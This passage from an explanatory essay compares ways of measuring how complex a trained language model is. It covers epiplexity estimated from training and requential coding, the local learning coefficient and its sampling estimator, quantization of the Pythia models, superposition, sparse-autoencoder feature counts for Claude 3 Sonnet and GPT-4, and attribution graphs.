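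Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. The logarithm grows very slowly (the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40), so the theory does not guarantee that any data has a large epiplexity. Evidence for larger values has to come from experiments.

### Estimating epiplexity from training

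Searching through all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues search only among neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe each one's training. The quick method uses the loss curve, in the same way as the prequential code:

|P| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ))

Pᵢ is the network after i training steps, Zᵢ is the data it trains on next, and P_M is the final network. Suppose a network trains on five batches of a million tokens each, and its loss on them is 10, 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits per token. If the final network's loss would be about 3 bits per token on every batch, the excess is 7 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 11 bits. Multiplying by the million tokens in each batch gives an estimate of about 11 million bits. The estimate is zero for random data, because the loss stays level throughout. It is also low for data with one obvious pattern, because the loss drops at once and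 then stays level. The estimate is high only when the network keeps learning for a long time.

Badly tuned training would also prolong the learning. To guard against this, Finzi and colleagues vary the size of the network, the amount of training data and settings such as the learning rate, and keep the combination with the shortest total description. The time limit covers training and then using the network to encode the data:

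6ND + 2ND′ ≤ T

where D′ is the number of tokens in the data whose epiplexity they want to know.

The argument for this method has two acknowledged gaps. First, the method subtracts one upper limit from another, and the difference isn't necessarily an upper limit on anything. Second, the argument shows at best that a program of the estimated length exists, not that the program runs within the time limit.

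Their more rigorous method, requential coding, uses a teacher and a student. The teacher is a network that has trained on the real data. At each step it generates some text at random, and the student trains on that text. Anyone who can reproduce the text can repeat the student's training and arrive at the same weights. The sender and the receiver both keep a copy of the student as it is at each step, so the text takes only about as many bits as the gap between the teacher's predictions and the student's. This gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

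KL = Σ p_teacher × log₂(p_teacher / p_student)

If the teacher gives two possible words 50 per cent each, and the student gives them 25 and 75 per cent, the gap is 0.5 × log₂ 2 + 0.5 × log₂ (2/3) ≈ 0.21 bits. Transmitting a particular word that the teacher had already picked would take more than one bit on average. The lower figure is possible because any typical sample from the teacher will do, so random numbers shared by both sides can determine most of the choice.

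The sum of these gaps, plus a small overhead, is the length of an actual code that describes the student's weights and can be decoded in a known time. Computing this length usually takes two to ten times as long as using the loss-curve method. The loss-curve estimates are typically several times larger, but in the experiments the two methods mostly ranked datasets similarly.

### What the measurements show

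Cellular automata are a clear test case because very short programs can generate them. Each one here is a row of cells that are on or off, with a fixed rule that sets a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
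|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | regular | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | high | almost none |
| 54 | complex, partly predictable | medium | high |

The programs for the three rules are almost the same length, so given the starting rows, Kolmogorov complexity would barely distinguish between the results. But the loss curves show that the models learned rule 15 quickly, kept improving on rule 54 as training went on, and made no progress on rule 30.

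The order of the data also affects its epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues wrote each game in a large chess collection in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. It is easy to work out the final position from the moves but hard to do the reverse. The version with the position first had higher epiplexity and entropy. After further training, models that had learned from that version did about as well on chess puzzles as models that had learned from the other, and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

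Among three kinds of natural data, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. These measurements used models of up to 160 million parameters and a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99 per cent of it was random detail, such as exact pixel values. Even in text, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

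To reach the scale of current models, Finzi and colleagues extrapolated from published scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. Text again had the highest estimated epiplexity, at a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations. When computing power is plentiful, the formula makes epiplexity proportional to D′^(1 − β). With a typical β of 0.28, ten times as much text contains only about five times as much structure, presumably because much of the new text repeats what is in the old.

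More computing power usually reveals more structure, but with rule 54 it can also reveal less. One kind of model predicted the final row directly, and another worked through the intermediate rows. The direct model did better when computing power was low, and as computing power grew it probably learned more about the shapes that move along the row and what happens when they collide. Past a certain point, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, most likely by applying the rule repeatedly. The estimated epiplexity then fell abruptly, though the data had not changed.

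Altman's forecast that GPT-4 would be "trivial in a couple of decades" could in principle come true if future computers made some much shorter description usable. Finzi and colleagues think this is unlikely for natural data with any realistic amount of computation. A simulation of the world from the laws of physics might be a very short program that produces the text on the internet, but nobody could ever run it.

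### Ranking a model against a program

Of these methods, requential coding seems the most promising for comparing a language model with conventional software. It measures how many bits would be enough to rebuild a working model, just as the size of a compressed source file is the number of bits enough to rebuild a working program. Both numbers are upper limits on Kolmogorov complexity. The kernel's source compresses to around 170 megabytes with ordinary compression. There is no comparable figure for a large language model, because Finzi and colleagues used their method to compare datasets, with models at most about a thousandth the size of today's largest.

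Such a comparison would need the same time limit for both descriptions. Unpacking the kernel takes seconds, while rebuilding the model means repeating the student's whole training run. If both had a limit of a few seconds, the model's description would have to contain the weights, making it as long as a compressed weights file again. The comparison should also exclude comments from the kernel's source, and might use a compressor that exploits the regularities of C, since a general-purpose one makes the kernel look more complex than it is.

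Treating both files as data and measuring the epiplexity of each would work for the kernel's source, since language models learn a lot from code, but probably not for the model's weights. A network trained on the weights would probably learn little about them beyond their typical size, because most of their digits look random even to a good compressor. The weights would then count as nearly pure noise, like an encrypted copy of the kernel, although running the model shows that they contain a great deal of structure.

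## Counting only the parameters that matter

The digits of a trained network's weights look random partly because training could have ended at many other settings that work equally well. The unrolled two-neuron network from earlier is an example. Its neuron b computes x + y − 10, and the network adds 2b to its output when b is on. If we double the weights and the constant in b and reduce the output multiplier from 2 to 1, the output stays the same for every input. We could scale b by any other positive factor, as long as we divide its output multiplier by the same factor, and we could do the same with neuron a. The network therefore has eight parameters (two weights, a constant and an output multiplier for each neuron), but its output depends on only six independent quantities.

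Researchers call this kind of redundancy "degeneracy". A setting of the weights is degenerate if you can move the weights in some direction without changing the loss. Swapping the two neurons also doesn't change the output, but it jumps to a separate setting, so it doesn't reduce the number of parameters that matter.

Transformers have larger redundancies. Each layer runs several copies of the attention step in parallel, called heads, and each head uses two tables of parameters, A and B, to score how much one position should draw from another. Only the product ABᵀ affects the scores. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying A by any invertible k × k matrix and B by a matching inverse leaves this product unchanged, where k is the width of the head. This makes k² parameters redundant. In the smallest GPT-2, k is 64, so 4,096 of the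 98,304 parameters in A and B are redundant. Each head has a second pair of tables with the same symmetry. Over all 144 heads, the redundant parameters total about 1.2 million, only 1 per cent of the network's 124 million. If the network has far fewer than 124 million effective parameters, most of the difference must come from what it has learned.

### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe introduced in 2001, measures degeneracy without a list of symmetries. Take a setting of the weights at a minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. Let V(ε) be the volume they fill. For small ε,

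V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where λ is the learning coefficient and c is a constant. The multiplicity, m, is a whole number, usually 1, and when it is larger it adds a slowly changing correction. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, developed the local version (LLC), which describes the neighbourhood of one particular trained network.

Four small loss functions show how it works. The last is measured inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1.

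| Loss | V(ε) | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2√ε | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂)² | 4√ε × (1 + ½ ln 1/ε) | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 |

The loss w² stays below ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. The loss w⁴ is flatter near zero, so its interval shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. With two ordinary parameters, the low-loss region is a disc. The region for (w₁w₂)² is a cross, because the loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, and its long thin arms produce the logarithm.

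Halving ε adds λ bits to the length of a description that specifies the low-loss region. An ordinary parameter, which enters the loss as w², adds half a bit. If all d parameters enter this way, λ = d/2, so 2λ can serve as an effective number of parameters. A parameter with no effect on the loss counts as zero, and one that enters as w⁴ counts as half a parameter. Older methods based on the curvature of the loss can't distinguish these two cases, because the curvature of w⁴ is also zero at the minimum.

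λ and m are easy to calculate when the loss is a product of even powers, such as w₁² × w₂⁴. Each parameter with exponent 2k gets the value 1/(2k). The smallest value is λ, here 1/4, and m is the number of parameters that have it. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that a change of coordinates can turn any sufficiently smooth loss into such products, though the rule then needs a correction for how much the change stretches the volume. Finding the right coordinates for a real network is extremely hard, so researchers know exact values in only a few cases.

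One of those cases is the attention head. Varadarajan and colleagues worked out λ for a single head that learns to reproduce the scores of another head, the teacher, while the rest of the network stays fixed. The head in their model attends to the nodes of a graph instead of words in a text, but the algebra is similar. If the teacher uses the full width k, and the vectors have d numbers, then

λ = (2dk − k²) / 2

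With the dimensions of GPT-2's heads (d = 768, k = 64), 2λ is 94,208, the full count minus the 4,096 redundant parameters. If the teacher uses only 32 of its 64 dimensions, the more general formula reduces 2λ to 71,424. So two heads with the same number of parameters can have quite different effective sizes, depending on what they compute. The unused dimensions still add to 2λ because their parameters enter the loss as products, as in (w₁w₂)², and the loss rises when both factors move away from zero.

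### Estimating it by sampling

For a whole network nobody can calculate V(ε), so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from how fast the loss rises when the weights wander:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights)

Here n is the number of data points, and the loss uses natural logarithms (one unit, a nat, is about 1.44 bits). β sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss, and theory recommends 1/ln n. The sampling goes like this:

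1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Compute from a small batch of data which way is downhill, and move slightly in that direction.
3. Add a small pull back towards the trained weights, whose strength is a setting called γ, and a small random push to every weight.
4. Record the loss and repeat, thousands of times if possible.
5. Discard the early steps, when the loss is still climbing, and average the rest.

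If most random pushes barely affect the loss, the average loss and the estimate both stay low. Without the pull, ideal sampling gives the right answer on the small examples. When the loss is w², the average loss of the samples is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. When the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), and the same multiplication gives 1/4.

The sampler uses small batches to save time, so the usual mathematical guarantee doesn't apply. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) therefore compared it with a slower standard method on small ReLU networks and found nearly identical results. They also tested it on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi has derived the exact learning coefficient. These networks multiply the input by one table of weights after another with no activation function. A single table could compute the same function,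 so many of the parameters are redundant. The estimates closely matched Aoyagi's values for networks of up to 100 million parameters. In these networks, λ tends to fall as layers are added, even though the parameter count rises.

The estimator can also distinguish between networks that have the same number of parameters and similar training error. Lau and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on small colour photographs many times, changing one training setting at a time. Most runs reached almost zero loss on the training images. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) each gave a lower estimated LLC and higher accuracy on new images.

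### Complexity during training

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network small enough that exact values can be calculated. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is on at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six from them. This is an example of superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of its input) than a layer has neurons. Each input has three parameters, two for an arrow in the plane and one constant, which makes 18 in all. In the solutions that matter most, the arrows form a regular polygon.

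When all six arrows form a hexagon, the only change that leaves the loss the same is rotating them together. That leaves 17 effective parameters, so λ is half that, 8.5. In the pentagon solution, the sixth arrow has length zero and its constant is negative, so the network always outputs zero for that input. Small changes to those three parameters have no effect, and λ falls to 7. The pentagon's loss is 0.069, compared with 0.048 for the hexagon. A third solution keeps the pentagon but gives the sixth output a small positive constant, which serves as a fixed guess. It is as complex as the hexagon, with a λ of 8.5, but has a higher loss of 0.062.

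In Bayesian statistics, which weighs all settings of the parameters by how well they explain the data, the theory ranks such solutions by

n × loss + λ × ln n

and the lowest total wins. With few data points the simpler pentagon can win, but the first term grows faster than the second, so the hexagon wins in the end. Ordinary training doesn't follow this formula. Chen and colleagues nevertheless saw a similar progression in it, with long plateaus followed by sudden drops in the loss, and a jump in the estimated LLC at each drop.

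The results are less tidy for real language models. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters throughout its training. They divided the run into five stages, with boundaries where the LLC curve levelled off. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens and begun to use word position. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000 it formed an induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. They found no clear change in the fifth stage.

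The estimated LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the model was building the first part of this circuit. A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Its LLC fell for most of the later training. Over the same period, many weights in one of its final components went to zero, which would make other parameters irrelevant. A network can therefore become simpler by this measure while it is still improving, which a parameter count could not show.

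Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in the model after finding the stage boundaries, so the match between the changes and the boundaries suggests a link but doesn't show that one causes the other. The LLC is also strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. They report that the estimates were stable anyway, as long as the pull back towards the starting weights was strong.

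### The link to description length

The learning coefficient also gives the cost of describing a model in a two-part code (model first, then data). Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that there is such a code whose excess length is

R = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where n is the number of data points. The excess is the number of bits beyond what a sender would need who knew the true source of the data.

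In the proof, the sender and receiver agree on a grid of possible models. A model whose low-loss region fills a large share of the parameter space gets a short code, of length log(total volume / V(ε)). A finer grid shortens the part of the code that describes the data but lengthens the part that describes the model, and the total is shortest when ε is proportional to 1/n. With that choice, the ε^λ factor in the volume formula adds λ log n to the code length.

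With a million data points, log₂ n is about 20, so an ordinary parameter, with a λ of 1/2, adds about 10 bits to the complexity. Ten bits can specify a number to about one part in a thousand, which is roughly the precision with which it can be estimated from a million data points. A redundant parameter adds no bits, however many digits the file stores for it.

The theorem assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights exactly reproduces the distribution they came from. Neither assumption holds for internet text. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each long chunk of text as one data point, which makes the independence assumption more reasonable for the first stage of training. They say the theory does not yet cover what a model gains from fine-tuning.

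### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether the LLC predicts how well real models compress. They used Pythia, a family of open-weight language models trained on the same text in the same order. They took copies of models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of training. They quantized each copy by rounding its weights to a coarser and coarser grid until its loss rose by 0.5. The number of grid intervals at that point, n_q, measures how much precision the model needs, so a model with a higher n_q is harder to compress.

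For much of training, n_q rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC. Linear fits accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation in n_q, and other tolerances gave curves of similar shape. However, the fits leave out some of the copies, and the linear range differs between models. The rounding procedure failed altogether on the 90,000-step copies of two of the smaller models. A cruder way of choosing the grid gave worse linear fits.

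The straight line is also not quite the one their theory predicts. According to their informal argument, the number of bits needed per weight is about

log₂ n_q ≈ (λ / d) × log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of parameters. That makes the logarithm of n_q proportional to λ, whereas the reported lines are for n_q itself. Over a short range the two can look alike. The formula also drops constants and assumes a small ε. With ε at 0.5 and λ at its usual maximum of d/2, it gives half a bit per weight, which is far too little for any working model. The experiment can therefore show that the two quantities rise together, but it can't confirm the formula.

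A more serious problem is that n_q and the LLC both generally rise during training. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted n_q against the training step instead of against the LLC, the curves looked much the same. Anything else that grows steadily during training might fit about as well. A better test would compare models at the same step, trained in ways that give them different LLCs.

They also tried factorization, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of two narrower ones. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million parameters, and factoring it at width 1,000 reduces that to 8.2 million. Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less factorization, but the relation was not linear. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the tolerable amount stopped changing late in training while the LLC kept rising. Adding random noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern,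 but adding noise of the same size to every weight gave an unclear one, probably because the weights change in size during training. Removing whole attention heads gave results too erratic to compare.

### Sampler settings and data

The LLC estimates for Pythia were in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues list such "unrealistic values for large networks" among the method's problems. Nobody knows the true value for a large transformer, so the estimates can't be corrected as they could be for a deep linear network.

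The sampler's settings probably explain part of it. If the step size is too small, the sampler doesn't get far enough and the estimate comes out low, while steps that are too large make it unstable and the estimate too high. Too strong a pull towards the trained weights hides the shape of the loss. For a parameter that enters the loss as (h/2)w², ideal sampling with the pull included gives

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

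instead of ½. The Pythia runs used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. A parameter with h = 10 then counts half as much as it should, and one with h = 0.1 counts only 1 per cent as much. A network with billions of such mildly important parameters would seem to have very few.

Computing time is another constraint. The tests on the larger deep linear networks used 50,000 sampling steps, but those on the largest Pythia models used four runs of 100 steps each. Even so, a single estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about three and a half hours on a high-end chip. The β recommended by theory was also too small to give stable results on Pythia. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare LLC values only within one model's training, with the same settings, assuming that the errors stay roughly constant. Dividing an LLC of a few hundred by 6.9 billion to get the "useful share" of the parameters would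 be meaningless.

Researchers could test the sampler against the formulas of Varadarajan and colleagues, which give exact values for attention heads, including degenerate ones. Varadarajan and colleagues haven't run that test yet. Their result also covers only solutions in which the unused parameters are zero, and it assumes that the data is varied enough to reveal every change in ABᵀ. There is little independent evidence so far, because Edmund Lau and Daniel Murfet helped to develop the estimator, and at least one of them co-wrote each of the other works described here.

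Even a perfect estimate would depend on the data. A parameter that matters only for French has no effect on the loss if the data is all English, so the same file of weights has a different LLC for each collection of text. It also depends on how the parameters enter the model. Lau and colleagues show this with a model that has a single parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸ × f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) × f₂(x)

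Let f₁ return its input unchanged, and let f₂ be a huge table of random answers. If f₂ is the correct function, the best w is 0, the squared error grows as w¹⁶, and λ is 1/16. If f₁ is correct, the best w is 1 and λ is 1/2. The random table is therefore simpler by the LLC but far more complex by Kolmogorov complexity. The paper acknowledges that the example is contrived. It suggests that the two measures may be more closely related in real networks, where the weights work more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, but nobody has proved this.

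### Fine-tuning and hand-written code

A better-known measure of a language model's effective size is its intrinsic dimension, which is often tiny. It applies to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a new task. Researchers let the weights move only within a randomly chosen flat slice of the parameter space, and the intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of dimensions the slice can have and still give good results. With a 200-dimensional slice, training adjusts 200 numbers, each of which shifts many weights at once in fixed proportions. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues found in 2021 that 200 dimensions were enough for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to reach 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task.

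The 200 numbers describe a change to a model that has already learned a lot about language, so they don't imply that RoBERTa has only 200 effective parameters. Similarly, a 200-byte patch can add a feature to the Linux kernel, but it is useless without the kernel. The LLC concerns how tightly the data constrains the finished weights themselves. Urdshals and colleagues consider the relation between the two quantities unclear.

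Hand-written code has a kind of degeneracy, since a programmer can rename variables or reorder independent statements without changing what a program does. But it has no learning coefficient, because the definition requires parameters that can change by arbitrarily small amounts and a loss that responds gradually. The smallest possible change to source code is one character, and most such changes either break the program or, in a comment, do nothing. The share of one-character edits after which a program still passes its tests would measure how fragile the code is, but it would not give an exponent, because there is no ε to shrink toward zero.

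The numbers inside a program can change gradually, but they are a small part of it. In the function that counts exam passes, suppose the pass mark is 50 and all scores are whole numbers. Any limit above 49 and up to 50 gives the same count, so the low-error region never shrinks to a point, and λ is 0. λ would still be 0 if the function were ten times as long, because its complexity lies in the loop and the conditions, which cannot change gradually.

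## What interpretability research has counted inside models

The learning coefficient gives one number for a whole network but doesn't show what any of its parameters do, which is what interpretability researchers try to find out. If they could break a trained model into parts with identifiable roles, as a programmer can break a program into functions, they could count the parts and the connections between them. These counts would be closer than a parameter count to what most people mean by complexity.

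Researchers prefer to count features rather than neurons, because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Features are the properties of the input that a network represents. Researchers look for them in the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. Unlike the weights, the activations change with every token.

"Feature" has no agreed definition, which makes features hard to count. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Under the first, any function of the input is a feature, so a mixture of "cat" and "car" qualifies as much as "cat" does. Under the second, only properties that people understand are features, which excludes a chemical pattern that a protein-predicting network uses before any chemist has noticed it. They worked loosely with the third, under which a feature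 is a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to keep track of three features, say whether a text mentions rain, chess or Portugal, but can store only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

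- rain: (1, 0)
- chess: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Portugal: (−0.5, −0.87)

To store a text, the network adds up the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored pair by that feature's direction, number by number, adds the results and applies a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues write the whole process as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x lists the features, the columns of W are their directions, and b is a list of constants, all zero here.

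| Features present | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| rain and chess | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly, because the interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are present, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. So the scheme works well only if features rarely occur together. If each feature appears independently in 5 per cent of texts, about 95 per cent of the texts with any feature have exactly one.

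This is superposition, which also let the toy network in the previous section fit six inputs into two numbers. Elhage and colleagues measure how much room each feature gets with the formula

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one. The sum includes the feature itself. In the triangle, each feature gets 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3 of a dimension, and the three together use up both dimensions.

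Neural networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important in one dimension each and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

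A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. In the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the triangle, so a feature at full strength adds little to the reading for any other. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger ones, in which every feature has its own neuron and few neurons are active at once.

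If that is right, the size of the imaginary larger network would be a better measure of complexity than the number of neurons. But Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks, and suspect the tidy polygons are partly a quirk of the set-up. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the shapes change with the training objective, and that correlated features can form clusters and cycles instead.

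### Sparse autoencoders

We chose the directions in the toy example, but in a real model nobody knows what they are or how many there are. To find them, researchers train a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. The usual method is as follows.

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations x at one layer, a vector for each token.
2. Choose how many features the autoencoder will have. For each one, the autoencoder multiplies x by a row of weights, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. The result, fᵢ, is the feature's strength on that token.
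3. Rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
4. Train the autoencoder to make the error small while keeping few features active. Its loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + μ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, where μ sets the price of activity.
5. For each feature, collect the texts on which it is strongest and work out what they have in common.

The list of directions is called a dictionary. Researchers first showed that the method worked on small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. One feature they found responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they set this feature to ten times its highest normal strength, the model began to identify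 itself as the bridge.

Some of the features more closely resemble parts of a program. One responds to errors in code, such as a variable misspelt "rihgt", a division by zero or an invalid input, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Turning it up made the model report an error in code that had none. Another responds to functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. Turning it up made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and describe the function as returning a sum. These experiments show that the features affect the output, rather than only correlating with certain texts.

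The features also differ from neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of the features with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 per cent of those sampled, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

A month later, OpenAI published a measurement of GPT-4, the model Altman was talking about. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, at a layer five sixths of the way through the network. Their version keeps only the k strongest features for each token and sets the others to zero, instead of penalizing activity.

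| Model | Features in the dictionary | Still active after training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | about 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | about 15 million |

The last column leaves out "dead" features, which were not active on any token in a sample of 10 million. On average, fewer than 300 of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet were active on a given token.

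### Why the counts are not a property of the model

The exact numbers in the table are 2²⁰, 2²² and 2²⁵, which are round numbers in binary because people chose them before training started. The number of live features is partly an empirical result, but it depends heavily on technique. When Gao and colleagues changed how they trained the autoencoder, only 7 per cent of its features were inactive, compared with up to 90 per cent in some tests without those changes.

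A larger dictionary also divides the same material more finely. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. None of these is the correct number, because the same concept can be divided at different levels of detail. Larger dictionaries can also add new features. The two larger ones had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

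Whether a concept gets its own feature depends mostly on how often it appears in the text. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of others. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

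Gao and colleagues point out that choosing the number of features by reconstruction quality fails in the extreme case. An infinitely large dictionary could contain an entry for every possible activation vector, and would then reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature. We would learn nothing about the model's structure from the entries.

A measure of description length would penalize such a dictionary for its size, and real ones are large. Some that Gao and colleagues trained on the smallest GPT-2 had 131,072 features. Each feature has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, so a dictionary of that size uses about 201 million parameters to describe a single layer of a model that has 124 million in total. The dictionary makes the activations easier to read, but it isn't a shorter description of the model.

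The autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance, so up to a third of it was missing. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the unexplained share from the number of features n and the number allowed to be active k:

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

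With 32 active features, the formula gives 36 per cent for a dictionary of a million features and 30 per cent for one of 16 million. The second term doesn't contain n, so no dictionary would get below 20 per cent. This floor is an extrapolation, and a higher k lowers it a little. But if such a floor exists, the missing part isn't only rarer features that a bigger dictionary would capture. Gao and colleagues suggest that it might be noise or some other kind of structure.

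*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that some quantities vary along curves inside a model and that some concepts take up several dimensions. If a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, an autoencoder could approximate the circle with seven directions or with seventy, although we might prefer to count the circle as one thing.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the totals. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design but differed in size, allowing 32 active features in each case. Autoencoders for larger models needed more features to reach the same error. By this method, larger models contain more to describe, which a parameter count alone could not have shown.

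A count also treats every feature as equal, whether it detects green pixels or a dog's ear. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, gave each feature a complexity score of its own. They took 10,000 features, again a number chosen in advance, from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs. They then checked how well a simple linear formula could read each feature from the layers before it:

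complexity = 1 − the average, over all layers, of how much of the feature can be read there

If a perfect reading counts as 1, a feature that is fully readable in every layer has a complexity score of 0, and one that becomes readable only in the last of ten layers scores 0.9. By this measure, colours such as those of grass and sky were simple features, and ears and curved shapes were complex ones.

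Fel and colleagues found that the network learned simple features first and that complex ones tended to matter less to its decisions. As training went on, the features that mattered most became readable in earlier layers. A feature's complexity score therefore measures how many steps this particular network needs to compute it, and the score can fall during training even though the feature stays the same. Similarly, a programmer can make a result available earlier in a program by moving its calculation into an earlier function.

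### Tracing a computation

A list of features is something like a list of a program's variables. To see how the program works, we also need to know how one value leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for mapping such connections in graphs it calls attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's smallest commercial model.

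The method studies a substitute for the model, built from the original with three changes:

- In each layer, the step that transforms every vector separately no longer uses neurons. Features from a cross-layer transcoder take their place. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict the output of that step instead of reconstructing its input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones.
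- The attention step keeps the pattern it had when the original model processed the same prompt. The graph therefore shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it.
- Error nodes add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the substitute gives exactly the same output on that prompt.

With attention held fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

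contribution = strength of the first feature × weight of the connection

The input to a feature is the sum of the contributions it receives. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. If a "name a capital" feature contributes another 0.6, the total input is 1.6, most of which comes from the "Texas" feature.

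Lindsey and colleagues used a very similar case. The model answers "Austin" when given a sentence that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. They checked the graph by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and replacing the Texas features with California features made it answer "Sacramento".

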